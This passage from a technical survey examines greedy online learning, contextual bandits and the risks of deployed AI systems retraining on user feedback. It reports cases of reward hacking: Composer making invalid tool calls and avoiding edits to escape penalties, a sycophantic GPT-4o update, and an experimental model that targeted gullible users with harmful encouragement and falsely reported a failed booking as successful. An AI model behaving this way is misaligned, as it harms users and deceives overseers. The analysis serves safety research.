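The goal can also keep a greedy learner exploring. Dibaei Nia and Farnia (2026), in *Mixture-Greedy for Online Generative Model Selection*, study a learner that divides its requests among several image generators to produce a varied set of pictures. A mixture of generators can score higher than any one of them, so the greedy choice is often a mixture. They prove that, under certain conditions, every generator keeps getting a share of the requests. In their experiments, adding uncertainty bonuses only slowed the learner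 down.

### Users with different tastes

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026), a later paper about services that learn what each user likes, does include variety among users. All users share one set of features $\phi(x,a)$ that describes replies, and the service has to learn it. Each user $i$ has a weight vector $\lambda_i$, and the reward is $\lambda_i^\top\phi(x,a)$. For example, the features might be a reply's detail and friendliness, and users might differ in how much they care about each.

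The service draws every reply in a comparison from its penalised policy for that user, then refits the features and all the weights. Kang asks when users' choices can expose a mistake in the shared features. Take a wrong candidate with nearly the right user weights, and let $g(x,a)$ be the error in its features. The *user-diversity condition* requires

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(x,a)^\top G\,g(x,a)\big],\qquad G=\mathbb{E}[\lambda_i\lambda_i^\top],$$

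to stay above some positive number for every such candidate that would recommend wrong replies. The matrix $G$ measures how varied the users' weights are, much as the data matrix in earlier sections measured how varied the contexts were. A simple sufficient condition is that $G$ has a positive minimum eigenvalue, so that users' weights point in every direction.

If half of the users care only about detail, with weights (1, 0), and the other half care only about friendliness, with weights (0, 1), the minimum eigenvalue is 1/2 and any error in the features shows up in some users' choices. If all users care only about detail, the minimum eigenvalue is zero and no comparison can reveal an error in the friendliness feature.

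Kang proves that the greedy learner has bounded temperature-zero regret if the condition holds. If the condition fails, regret is at least of order $\log T$ for any learner whose random policy stays within a fixed factor of the reference model. Both results also assume that the candidate features and weights are bounded and vary continuously, and that under every candidate, each user's best reply beats the others by a minimum gap.

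The second half of this result appears never to apply, because user diversity cannot fail under those assumptions. The expression above is the average over users of $(\lambda_i^\top g)^2$, the squared error in their rewards. As it approaches zero, the wrong candidate gives every user almost exactly the right rewards. Since the best reply leads by a minimum gap, the candidate must then recommend the right reply, so it is harmless. Kang's theorem for logged data supports this. It shows, without assuming user diversity, that errors fall exponentially when all replies come from the reference model. A learner that collected its data that way would have bounded regret, which would contradict the logarithmic lower bound if diversity could fail.

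So the minimum gap and the random replies together guarantee bounded regret. The gap is a demanding assumption for a language model, because two of its possible replies can differ by a single comma. Kang suggests treating replies as equal when the difference in their quality is imperceptible. User diversity may still matter for people who are not yet in the data, since the theorem covers only a fixed set of users. If everyone so far has cared only about detail, an error in the friendliness feature does not harm them, but the service could recommend the wrong reply to the first user who cares about friendliness.

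The constants again depend heavily on the penalty. With two replies per comparison and rewards between −1 and 1, raising $\eta$ from 1 to 2 multiplies the main term in Kang's bound by at least $e^8$, or about 3,000.

Kang also simulated ten users, each with 100 contexts and 100 possible replies, for 400,000 rounds. The user weights were varied, and the best reply always led by at least 1 point.

| η | Temperature-zero regret after 200,000 rounds | After 400,000 rounds | Last round with a wrong top reply |
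|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37,805 | 37,805 | 102,781 |
| 1 | 40,630 | 40,902 | 379,720 |
| 2 | 41,351 | 41,362 | 225,496 |

Regret almost stopped growing in the simulation, as the theorem predicts. But there was only one run for each value of $\eta$, all on the same problem. Every run had user diversity, so the simulation does not test whether diversity is necessary. Temperature-zero regret also leaves out the random replies. In every round, one of the two replies was picked at random from the user's 100 possible replies. Over a whole run, there were 400,000 of these random replies, and about 99 per cent of them were not the user's best.

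### When the agent cannot affect what it needs to learn

All the results so far concern a single reply. An agent that books a trip or repairs a program takes many steps, and each step affects what it sees next. The standard model is a *Markov decision process*, in which the agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state that depends on the previous state and the action. An *episode* is one complete task of $H$ steps.

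*Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent doesn't need to explore if the only thing it doesn't know is an *exogenous* process, meaning one that its actions cannot affect. The main example is a shop that decides how much stock to order. The shop knows its prices, its costs and how orders change its stock, but not how demand will develop.

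Suppose the shop earns 2 points for each unit it sells and loses 1 for each unit left over. It orders 4 units and customers want 6, so it sells all 4 and earns 8 points. Once it knows the demand, it can calculate what any other order would have earned that day. For example, ordering 6 would have earned 12 points, and ordering 8 would have earned 10.

Liang and colleagues' basic algorithm counts how often each level of demand follows each other level and treats these frequencies as the true probabilities. It then computes the best plan by working backwards from the last step. Over $K$ episodes, its regret is at most of order

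$$H^2\,|\Xi|\,\sqrt K,$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $|\Xi|$ is the number of possible states of the outside process. The number of stock levels and possible orders does not matter. In a simulation with five steps, five outside states and 250 episodes, the algorithm had lower regret than a version with optimistic estimates. (The bound itself is no help at that scale. With constants set to 1 it is about 1,980, but nobody could lose more than 1,250 points.)

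A second algorithm handles continuous stock levels with a linear model. It also needs varied features, but the engineer provides them by choosing representative states for the calculation, so the traffic does not have to be varied. If the linear model is wrong, the regret bound gains a term proportional to $K$.

The shop must also be able to observe demand itself. If it records only sales and orders 4 units when customers want 6, it learns only that they wanted at least 4. A shop that underestimates demand would then order too little and might never see evidence that its estimate is too low.

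### When the agent changes what happens next

Unlike the shop, most AI agents need to learn how the world responds to their actions. The shop can replay yesterday's demand against a different order because customers would have wanted the same 6 units whatever it ordered. The help service can't replay a conversation this way, because if it sent a walk-through and the user gave up, the record doesn't show how that user would have answered a clarifying question, or what the service could have done with the answer.

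Liang and colleagues prove that this loss matters. If the agent does not know how its actions change the state, or does not know the rewards, every purely exploiting algorithm has linear regret on at least one problem. They conclude that the exogenous structure is necessary, but this is true only in the worst case. Bastani and colleagues' greedy learner doesn't know the rewards either, and it succeeds when its users are varied enough.

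Accidental discoveries are also much rarer when a task takes many steps. Suppose an agent underrates a strategy that yields a reward only after five steps, and at each step the strategy's action looks worse by 0.5. With the random policy from the table and $\eta=4$, the agent takes the worse-looking action 12 per cent of the time, so it does so five times in a row in only about one task in 42,000. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers only single replies and leave tasks with several steps to future work.

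There is one positive result for greedy agents that do affect their future states. Civitavecchia and Papini (2025), in *Exploration-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, were looking for an alternative to exploration where it is costly or dangerous. They study *least-squares value iteration*, which estimates the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the estimated value of the best action in the next state. It fits these values as weighted sums of $d$ features, and the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. If the features are diverse enough, expected regret over $K$ episodes is at most of order

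$$H^3\sqrt{\frac{dK}{\lambda_0}},$$

where $\lambda_0$ measures the diversity. The theorem assumes that the linear model stays accurate when the agent works backwards from one step to the previous one, and the experiments used synthetic problems that fit the theory.

Task length matters most in this bound. To guarantee the same average loss per task, an agent whose tasks are twice as long needs 64 times as many of them. Diversity is also harder to get, because the situations an agent meets late in a task depend on what it did earlier. A programming agent may receive thousands of very different requests, but if it always rewrites the code before running any tests, it will never collect data on what running them first would have revealed.

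## Which of these conditions does a deployed system's own traffic break?

The theorems mostly assume that the learner does not influence its traffic, that the world stays the same, and that feedback measures what the company wants. Some companies now retrain models on their users' reactions several times a day, so we can compare these assumptions with real systems.

### Systems that learn from their users

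Cursor, which makes a code editor, has described two such systems in detail. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how the company trains Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Rolling out a new version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

In a simplified version of the reward, Tab earns 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one they reject, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion has an expected reward of $0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$, so Tab should show it when $p$ is above 25 per cent. The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before for the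 same number of requests, but saw fewer that they didn't want.

Tab also learns nothing when it shows no suggestion, so a greedy version that underrated some kind of suggestion would never show it and never correct the estimate. Cursor's training method reduces this risk by letting the model act randomly and reinforcing actions that earn a high reward. Tab is therefore good evidence that a system can learn from its traffic, but not that a greedy system can.

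*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar process for Composer, Cursor's model for carrying out whole programming tasks. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, checks it for regressions and can release a new version every five hours. In a live comparison, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent.

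Other systems learn from use in less direct ways. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) trains personal agents on users' replies, corrections and repeated questions. *Sleep-Time Training* (2026) updates an agent's weights from the day's interactions while its user is away, though the test covered only one synthetic user over four days. According to *Next-Generation Agentic Reinforcement Learning Systems Enable Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), most agents in large companies still stay frozen after release until people collect new data, retrain the model and redeploy it.

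### Users who react to the system

Bastani and colleagues' assumption of independent contexts fails when users respond to how the system treated them.

Suppose 1,000 novices and 1,000 experts use the help service every month. The service underrates walk-throughs, so it sends everyone short replies. Each month a fifth of the remaining novices stop using it, compared with 2 per cent of the experts. After a year about 69 novices and 785 experts are left, and the novices' share has fallen from half to 8 per cent. If novices rate short replies at −0.4 on average and experts at 0.4, the average rating has risen from 0 to 0.34, not because the replies have improved but because most of the people who would have preferred a walk-through have left.

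Past actions can also affect the next context within a single session. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, used a filter with 11 features to decide whether to show a suggestion. One feature was whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, so each decision affected the context for the next. Recommender systems can also change users' preferences. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which maximising feedback gave a recommender an incentive to influence people in harmful ways.

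Kannan and colleagues' theorems on greedy learning allow an adversary that reacts to past actions, so they cover the case where users leave because of a bad reply, as long as the remaining contexts vary at random and the true weights stay fixed. But the guarantee covers only contexts that arrive, so it does not extend to the users who left, however varied the remaining users are.

In predictive policing, a system's decisions can distort its data even when the world does not react to them. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models one officer and two areas. Each day the officer visits one area, chosen at random with probability proportional to the incidents recorded there so far. Any crime the officer finds adds to that area's count.

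If the areas have equal crime rates and start with one recorded incident each, the long-run share of patrols in the first area is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. If the rates are 10 and 11 per cent, all patrols eventually go to the second area. This is a success if the only goal is to find as much crime as possible, because the second area is the better choice every day. Ensign and colleagues count it as a failure because they want patrols to be proportional to crime.

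They also ran the model with figures from Oakland. Based on estimated drug use, 56.7 per cent of patrols should have gone to the first of two neighbourhoods, but the simulation ended up sending all of them there. Crimes that residents report do not depend on where the police go, so including them weakens the effect. When these reports and the crimes police find on patrol are weighted equally, the formula still sends about 60 per cent of patrols to the first neighbourhood.

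The remedy of Ensign and colleagues is to discard some of the incidents that officers discover, rather than to add more varied neighbourhoods. If officers visit one of two areas 90 per cent of the time, the system discards 90 per cent of the incidents they discover there and 10 per cent of those in the other area. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program, this brought the predictions close to the correct ratio. (A least-squares learner would not need the correction, because it averages results per visit instead of counting incidents.) However, the correction only works because both areas have some chance of a visit, which a greedy rule would not give them. The correction also assumes that police find crime at its true rate, which Ensign and colleagues consider doubtful.

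### Contexts that come once in a million

Covariate diversity can hold with a constant so small that it is useless in practice. Suppose one request in a million is of a kind for which the usual reply is wrong. The wait for such requests depends mainly on the amount of traffic:

| What the company waits for | 10,000 requests a day | 400 million requests a day, as for Tab |
|---|---|---|
| First case, on average | 100 days | 3.6 minutes |
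| 95 per cent chance of at least one case | 300 days | 11 minutes |
| 100 cases | 27 years | 6 hours |
| 100 cases that get the other reply, if 1 per cent do so at random | 2,700 years | 25 days |

If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of 100 of them has a standard error of 0.05, which is small enough to detect a large mistake. A company the size of Cursor can therefore reasonably rely on volume, but the help service cannot, because its software will probably be obsolete long before it handles 100 cases.

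Even a large live test can miss rare contexts. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) compared three versions of a chatbot on real users, with at least a million prompts per version. In exactly a million prompts, a one-in-a-million context has a 37 per cent chance of never appearing.

Whether more diversity helps depends on the model. If each kind of request has its own weights, new kinds of user only divide the traffic into smaller parts. If all requests share a few weights, the service can learn them from ordinary requests and apply them to a rare one, but ordinary traffic doesn't show whether they hold for the rare request.

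Personalisation, by contrast, could reduce the traffic each version learns from. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for specific organisations. If a version learned only from an organisation with a thousandth of the traffic, each rare case would take a thousand times as long to appear.

### Tasks and users that change

A changing mix of users does not necessarily break the conditions of Kim and Oh's theorem, which allows the distribution of contexts to change over time as long as the weights that connect contexts to rewards stay fixed. In real deployments, both can change. *CLaaS* (2026) notes that deployed agents meet shifts in users' requests, tool definitions and environments. As an example of a shift in requests, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice,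 which the company had not seen as much a year earlier.

*CLaaS* treats such drift as a reason to learn continually from use. Drift is a good argument against freezing a model, since a frozen model cannot adapt, but a weaker one for greedy learning, which can detect changes only in the outcomes of actions it still takes.

Suppose the help service estimates the value of short replies at 0.4 from a million ratings, and correctly values walk-throughs at 0.3. A redesign of the software then makes short replies worthless. If the service gives old and new ratings equal weight, it will take another 333,000 ratings for the average for short replies to fall to 0.3 and the service to switch. If the redesign had instead raised the value of walk-throughs to 0.6, a service whose users were all alike would have kept giving short replies and never collected the ratings needed to detect the change.

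More diversity does help here, because if users differ enough that some always get walk-throughs, the service keeps receiving fresh ratings of both replies and can detect a change in either. The service must also discount old data. Cursor does this by training almost entirely on reactions to the current version, but a model that learns only from recent data has no data on replies it has stopped giving.

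### Models that are too simple, or too flexible

The theorems assume that the learner's model can represent the true rewards. Copilot's filter was a logistic regression, which Bastani and colleagues' theorem can cover if the features are right and the actions compete for varied contexts. Cursor decided against a separate filter because it wanted to use the much richer description of the code that Tab had learned. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain presume that Tab has some internal estimate of the chance of acceptance, but they let training determine its form.

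More varied users do not fix a model that is too simple. Suppose walk-throughs suit both beginners and people with very advanced problems, while everyone in between prefers short replies. The true advantage of a walk-through is $z^2-0.25$, where $z$ is the user's experience, but the service fits a straight line. Suppose also that the service has the best possible data, with ratings of both replies from every kind of user.

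If $z$ is uniform between −0.8 and 0.8, the best-fitting line is flat, at about −0.04, so the service sends everybody a short reply and loses 0.068 per round. If a wider range of people use it and $z$ runs from −1 to 1, the line rises to 0.08. The service then makes a different mistake, sending everybody a walk-through, and its loss rises slightly to 0.083 per round despite the greater variety. Exploratory actions wouldn't have helped either, unless someone had looked at the errors and added $z^2$ to the model.

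A more flexible model is less likely to be wrong, but it leaves more room for decoys. Slivkins and colleagues found decoys in almost every problem where the learner assumes only that similar cases have similar rewards. A company therefore has to choose between a simple model that may be wrong and a flexible one that its traffic may not contain enough information to determine. It is unclear where a large language model falls between the two.

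### Feedback that rewards the wrong thing

The theorems assume that the learner observes the reward plus noise that averages zero. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that users rarely give a numerical reward and that a deployed model mostly gets text, such as an error message or a description of what happened. Somebody has to convert this text into numbers, and the system also learns from any mistakes in the conversion.

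Cursor found two such mistakes in Composer's training. It originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits kept falling until Cursor changed the reward.

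Errors of this kind do not average out over a large and varied population. Suppose the average rating of an action $a$ in context $x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid x,a]=v(x,a)+b(x,a),$$

where $v$ is the true value to the user and $b$ is a bias. More ratings reduce the noise, but they also estimate $b$ more precisely. If an honest reply has a value of 0.5 and no bias, and a flattering one has a value of 0.3 and a bias of 0.3, a perfect learner will always choose flattery.

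OpenAI had this problem with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become *sycophantic*. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

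OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the users in a small live test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went with the users' reaction. It had no evaluation that specifically measured sycophancy.

GPT-4o's users were diverse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million weekly users "across every culture and context". It says that the update focused too much on short-term feedback, and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The case doesn't isolate the effect of user ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. GPT-4o also wasn't a greedy bandit. But the failure did not come from too little information about any action, so neither varied contexts nor exploratory actions would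 have prevented it.

#### When variety helps the system find its victims

Varied contexts can make biased feedback more dangerous because the learner can use them to tell which users will reward bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues tested this by repeatedly training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, on conversations with simulated users, labelled with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In one setting, users talked about problems such as drug use, and some gave good ratings when the model encouraged the habit.

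When only 2 per cent of users were "gameable" in this way, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions, encouraged their harmful behaviour and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This behaviour maximises reward if, for example, a harmful reply earns 1 from gameable users and −1 from everyone else, while an honest reply earns 0 from gameable users and 1 from everyone else.

- If the model cannot tell the users apart, the harmful reply averages −0.96 and the honest one 0.98, so it always gives the honest one.
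- If it can tell them apart, it earns the most by giving gameable users the harmful reply and everyone else the honest one, for an average of 1.00.

The model found these strategies without deliberate exploration. Williams and colleagues note that their training method relies only on random variation in the model's replies, yet harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Kang's theorem about users with different tastes would not rule this out. It assumes that users' choices reflect their true rewards, so a service that met all its conditions would learn very accurately which users like being encouraged to take drugs.

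In another setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and gave bad ratings when the model admitted it, so the model learned to report a successful booking. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the model stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking. Mixing in ordinary safety data improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but worked poorly in the conversations about personal problems, even when it made up three-quarters of the training examples. When 2 per cent of users were gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original on tests for sycophancy and toxicity, even without the added safety data.

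All of these users were simulated, and the gameable ones had descriptions that made them sound gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that the result does not depend on those particular descriptions, and that harmful behaviour also emerged in larger models. They did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons, so the experiments show that ordinary training can produce such targeting, but not how often it does in commercial systems.

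#### The case for real feedback

Defenders of learning from traffic argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated reward. Jackson and colleagues concede that the risk of such *reward hacking* is greater in live training, but argue that people trying to get work done will notice it, making each attempt a "bug report". *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), about a deployed video recommender, also argues that direct feedback reduces reward hacking compared with a separate model that predicts what users want. In its live test, training on direct feedback raised watch time by 0.61 per cent, while training on the predictive model raised it by 0.54 per cent.

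The argument works best when users can see the result and care about the same thing as the company. A programmer usually notices code that does not run. But a person whose chatbot agrees with a bad plan may be delighted, and the traveller whose ticket does not exist finds out only after giving the rating. Even in Composer's case, Cursor discovered the fall in editing through its own monitoring. The recommender's test cannot show whether users benefited, because watch time goes up whether people enjoy the videos more or just find it harder to stop. In the live chatbot test, the most strongly trained version received 28 per cent more "Love" reactions, but it also started ending conversations unnecessarily.

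Paid raters can be fooled too, but Williams and colleagues see one advantage in using them. The model usually has no information about the person who will rate its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A deployed assistant may have months of a user's messages in its memory, which makes its contexts far more varied and also gives it far more clues about what that user can be talked into.

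## Does low regret mean that the learning was safe?

A company that uses a greedy learner can truthfully tell its users that the learner never picks an action just to find out what happens. But the company can't promise that nobody will be harmed while the system learns, because the learner's reason for choosing an action doesn't determine what the action does.

The risk in a trial is *intended*, because somebody accepts it in return for information, while a greedy learner's risk is *incidental*, because it comes from acting on an estimate that may be wrong. Suppose a hospital's software rates one drug at 0.40 after 10,000 patients and another at 0.42 after three. The greedy rule prescribes the second drug. If outcomes vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the software has no earlier evidence, there is a 47 per cent chance that the second drug is worse. An upper-confidence-bound algorithm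 would also choose the second drug, because it adds a bonus for uncertainty. The patient runs the same risk under both algorithms, although only the upper-confidence-bound algorithm counts as exploring.

The first users run the most risk. The greedy algorithm's first few actions are essentially random, and Bastani and colleagues see no real difference between this and starting with a few random trials of each action. With 93 features, as in the warfarin data, at least 93 patients would have to receive a given dose before the software had any estimate for that dose. Later users do much better, because the bound on the expected loss in round $t$ falls roughly like $1/t$. If actual losses followed the same pattern, the first 1,000 of a million users would bear about half of the total loss.

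### What varied contexts imply about a harmful action

Suppose one of the help service's two replies contains instructions that wipe the user's settings. Every user who gets it loses 1 point, while users who get the other reply lose nothing. Having varied users would not stop the service from sending the dangerous reply, because covariate diversity guarantees that each reply goes to at least a share $\lambda_0/x_{\max}^2$ of users, whatever the estimates are. On the disk, this share is one in eight. At that minimum rate, the chance that none of the first 100 users gets the dangerous reply is about 1 in 630,000.

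This guarantee lets a greedy learner correct an underestimate. But it also applies to an action whose low estimate is correct, so the learner keeps taking that action too.

The theorem can still guarantee low regret because its assumptions rule out an action that is bad for everyone. In the linear model, a reply that harms the user at $x$ by one point must benefit the user at $-x$ by one point, so no set of weights can represent a reply that harms everybody.

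If the dangerous reply exists anyway, the service never learns to avoid it. Its dividing line always passes through the centre of the disk, so half of its users still get the dangerous reply after ten years. Greedy-First would not detect the problem, because the contexts in which the service sends each reply vary four times as much as Greedy-First's test requires. Adding an intercept would let the service learn that the reply is bad for everyone, but it would also break the diversity condition. Even with an intercept, the service would have no estimate for the reply until at least three users had received it.

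Other results on greedy learning allow for actions that are bad for everyone. One is Bastani and colleagues' weaker theorem for several actions, but its learner begins by trying each action on a number of randomly chosen users. Raghavan and colleagues point out that in the shared-parameter model with disturbances, one action may be the best in every round, so the others may be arbitrarily bad.

The shared-parameter model also has a safety advantage, because the learner can sometimes predict harm without causing it. If the help service has learned from ordinary replies that detail has a weight of 0.5 and reading time a weight of −0.3, it can predict −0.22 for a reply at (0.1, 0.9) that it has never sent. This works only if the harm depends on features that the service records. The service could not predict the harm from the reply that wipes settings unless some feature distinguished that reply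 from harmless ones and the service had already seen what that feature does.

### Rare disasters

Suppose the help service can attach a repair script to its replies. The script usually makes a reply worth 0.1 points more than a walk-through, but once in 10,000 uses it erases the user's files, a loss of 10,000 points. So its expected value is about 0.9 points lower than a walk-through's.

The chance that the script erases nobody's files in its first 10,000 uses is

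$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\Big)^{10{,}000}\approx 0.37.$$

In that case the company records a gain of 1,000 points, but its regret is 9,000 because regret depends on expected rewards. The company would need about 30,000 uses without an erasure to be 95 per cent confident that the true erasure rate was below 1 in 10,000.

If all users were alike, a greedy learner would keep sending the script until it first erased someone's files. That erasure would almost always pull the script's average rating below that of a walk-through, and the learner would never send the script again. The first erasure comes after 10,000 uses on average, so expected regret levels off at about 9,000 points. Constant regret is better than the logarithmic bound in the main theorem. Over a million rounds, the regret averages 0.009 points per round, yet the learner is almost certain to have erased somebody's files.

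The script satisfies the assumption that losses are bounded, which limits only the *expected* loss from a wrong choice, here 0.9. The erasures enter the theorem through the noise constant $\sigma$, which would have to rise from 0.5 to about 2,300, making the main constant in the regret bound roughly 20 million times larger. An exploring learner would not have avoided the erasure, because it would also have tried the script and favored it after good early results.

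One response is to change the learner's objective. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines the payoff in each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. It multiplies the payoffs instead of adding them, because the product is the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run.

The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose the chance of catastrophe in round $t$ is $1/(t+1)$. Over 10,000 rounds these chances add up to about 8.8, or 0.0009 per round, and the sum grows only like $\log T$. But the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is

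$$\frac12\times\frac23\times\frac34\times\dots\times\frac{10{,}000}{10{,}001}=\frac{1}{10{,}001}.$$

Plaut and colleagues therefore require the learner's *total* extra risk over the whole run, not just the average, to approach zero as runs get longer. They measure extra risk relative to a human mentor whom the learner can ask for help.

### Harm that cannot be undone

A contextual bandit model assumes that actions don't affect later contexts, so even if the service has just erased someone's files, the next user's situation is unchanged. This assumption doesn't hold for an agent that can send messages or spend money, because its actions change the situations it faces later.

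Suppose an agent buys stock for a small shop from an account that holds 500 points, and earns the shop 20 points a day. On day 10 of 1,000, it pays a forged invoice that empties the account, so it can't buy anything after that. We can measure its regret in two ways.

- One compares the agent with the best choices available in the situations it actually reached. The loss is about 500 points, and regret then stops growing, because with an empty account every choice earns nothing.
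- The other compares it with a careful agent that started from the same position. That agent would have kept the 500 points and earned another 19,800 over the remaining 990 days.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) criticise guarantees of the first kind because they count an agent as successful even after it has ruined everything. They argue that nearly all learning theory assumes in some form that errors can be repaired. Some proofs assume that the agent is reset at regular intervals, and others that it can always return to any state it has left. The assumption that errors can be repaired fails for a self-driving car, which can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

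The "Heaven or Hell" problem illustrates the difficulty. An agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. A greedy agent that breaks ties at random ends up in Hell half the time. Neither varied contexts nor exploration helps, because by the time the agent learns from its mistake, it has no further choice to make.

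Low regret by the second measure is some evidence of safety, because an agent that is likely to ruin itself early in a long run can't keep this regret low. But a disaster near the end adds little regret. Paying the forged invoice on day 1,000, for example, would add only about 500 points. The measure also counts only harm that appears in the reward. If the agent emails the shop's customer list to a supplier, the supplier may reply with thanks and a discount, and the agent would record a success even though the disclosure can't be undone.

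### Who pays for the learning

Regret also adds up losses across people, so the total can be low even when a small group bears large losses. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) treats this burden as an *externality*, a side effect that one party's presence has on another. For example, an exploratory action burdens the present user for the benefit of future users.

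They also found that data from a majority can make a minority worse off. In their example, an app directs drivers over one of two bridges. The majority, 95 per cent of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. Most of the minority can reach only the bottom bridge, but one in 20 minority drivers can use either.

When everybody uses the app, an upper-confidence-bound algorithm has far more data on the top bridge, so it sends drivers who can take either bridge over the bottom one to collect more data on it. If only the minority used the app, the algorithm would have more data on the bottom bridge and would send those drivers over the top one. When the top bridge is slightly better, the minority's regret is of order $\sqrt T$ with the majority present but stays constant without it. When the bottom bridge is better, the majority's presence helps the minority. No algorithm can guarantee the better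 of the two outcomes in both cases.

The harm in this example is tiny. The difference between the bridges is $1/\sqrt T$, so with a million drivers it is 0.001. Only 2,500 drivers have a choice, so together they could lose at most 2.5 points. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, call the example "somewhat pathological" because the difference shrinks as the run gets longer. They show that if the difference stays fixed, the majority's data can't harm the minority in the long run, though it may early on.

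The 2018 paper also shows that if contexts have the random disturbances described earlier, the batched greedy learner's regret for the minority is close to the lowest any algorithm could achieve, whether that algorithm learns from everyone or from the minority alone. This holds on average over a prior and up to logarithmic factors.

Baek and Farias identify a more serious problem when an algorithm deliberately explores with as little regret as possible. Their main example can be adapted to the help service. Novices' usual reply is worth 0.5 to them, and experts' usual reply is worth 0.7. A new kind of reply is worth 0 to both, but the service doesn't know this. Trying it on a novice adds 0.5 to total regret, and trying it on an expert adds 0.7, so running all the trials on novices gives the lowest total regret. For problems of this kind without contexts, Baek and Farias prove that every algorithm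 with the lowest possible total regret leaves the worst-off group no better off than if that group had learned alone.

The other group gets the information without any exploration of its own. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2018) shows that a learner on its own must accept regret of order $\log t$, while one that watches another learner explore can have constant regret. Sometimes it only needs to see how often the other learner takes each action. A company that advertises that it never experiments may be free riding on a competitor's experiments.

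To share the burden, Baek and Farias use the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of the groups' gains compared with learning alone. If any group gains nothing, the product is zero. Under this solution, experts in the help service example would take about a quarter of the trials, and total regret would be about 10 per cent higher in the long run. In a simulation of 3,000 rounds, total regret was 4.7 per cent higher.

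They also calculated long-run regret for warfarin patients of three races, using a linear model fitted to the patient data. The figures below are multiples of $\log T$.

| Group | Each group learns alone | Lowest total regret | Nash bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| B | 74.8 | 5.6 | 25.4 |
| C | 78.6 | 71.1 | 54.0 |
| Total | 179.1 | 78.6 | 79.4 |

Pooling the data cuts total regret by more than half, but almost all of the benefit goes to groups A and B. Nash bargaining raises group C's gain from 7.6 to 24.6 and increases total regret by only 1 per cent, so a hospital that tracked only the total would hardly notice the difference.

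Variety among users can remove this conflict. If the new reply were the best one for novices, they would get it anyway, and their ratings would help experts without leaving anyone worse off. But greedy learning has no rule for sharing the losses it does cause, so they fall on whoever arrives first and on groups whose best action the learner has wrongly abandoned, such as the warfarin patients who never got the high dose.

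### What greedy learning does avoid

Greedy learning does meet the ethical objection to exploration that Kannan and colleagues raised. A doctor who follows a greedy rule can honestly tell each patient that, on the evidence so far, no other treatment looks better for them. A doctor whose rule includes random trials can't always say this. The difference matters even if both rules lead to the same number of bad outcomes, because patients expect their doctor to act in their interest.

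Greedy learning may also do less harm in total. Suppose the help service's users are spread over the disk and the service gives 2 per cent of them a random reply. Out of a million users, about 10,000 would get the worse reply because of this, and together they would lose about 4,200 points. With a greedy learner, a million users would lose about 6 points in total from all its mistakes, by the large-sample approximation used earlier.

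But careful exploration loses much less than that. If the service instead ran one trial of each reply at intervals that double, as in Goldenshluger and Zeevi's algorithm, about 40 users in a million would take part, and they would lose 8 or 9 points in total. The company would also know beforehand which rounds were trials, so it could ask those users for consent and leave out anyone for whom a bad reply would be dangerous. A greedy service cannot do this, because any of its million users might get a reply based on a bad estimate.

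## What can limit harm while a system learns?

A company can limit the harm from bad replies even if it can't tell which users will get them. Methods for doing this require something a greedy learner doesn't need, such as a policy the company already trusts, an action it knows to be safe, or a person who can take over.

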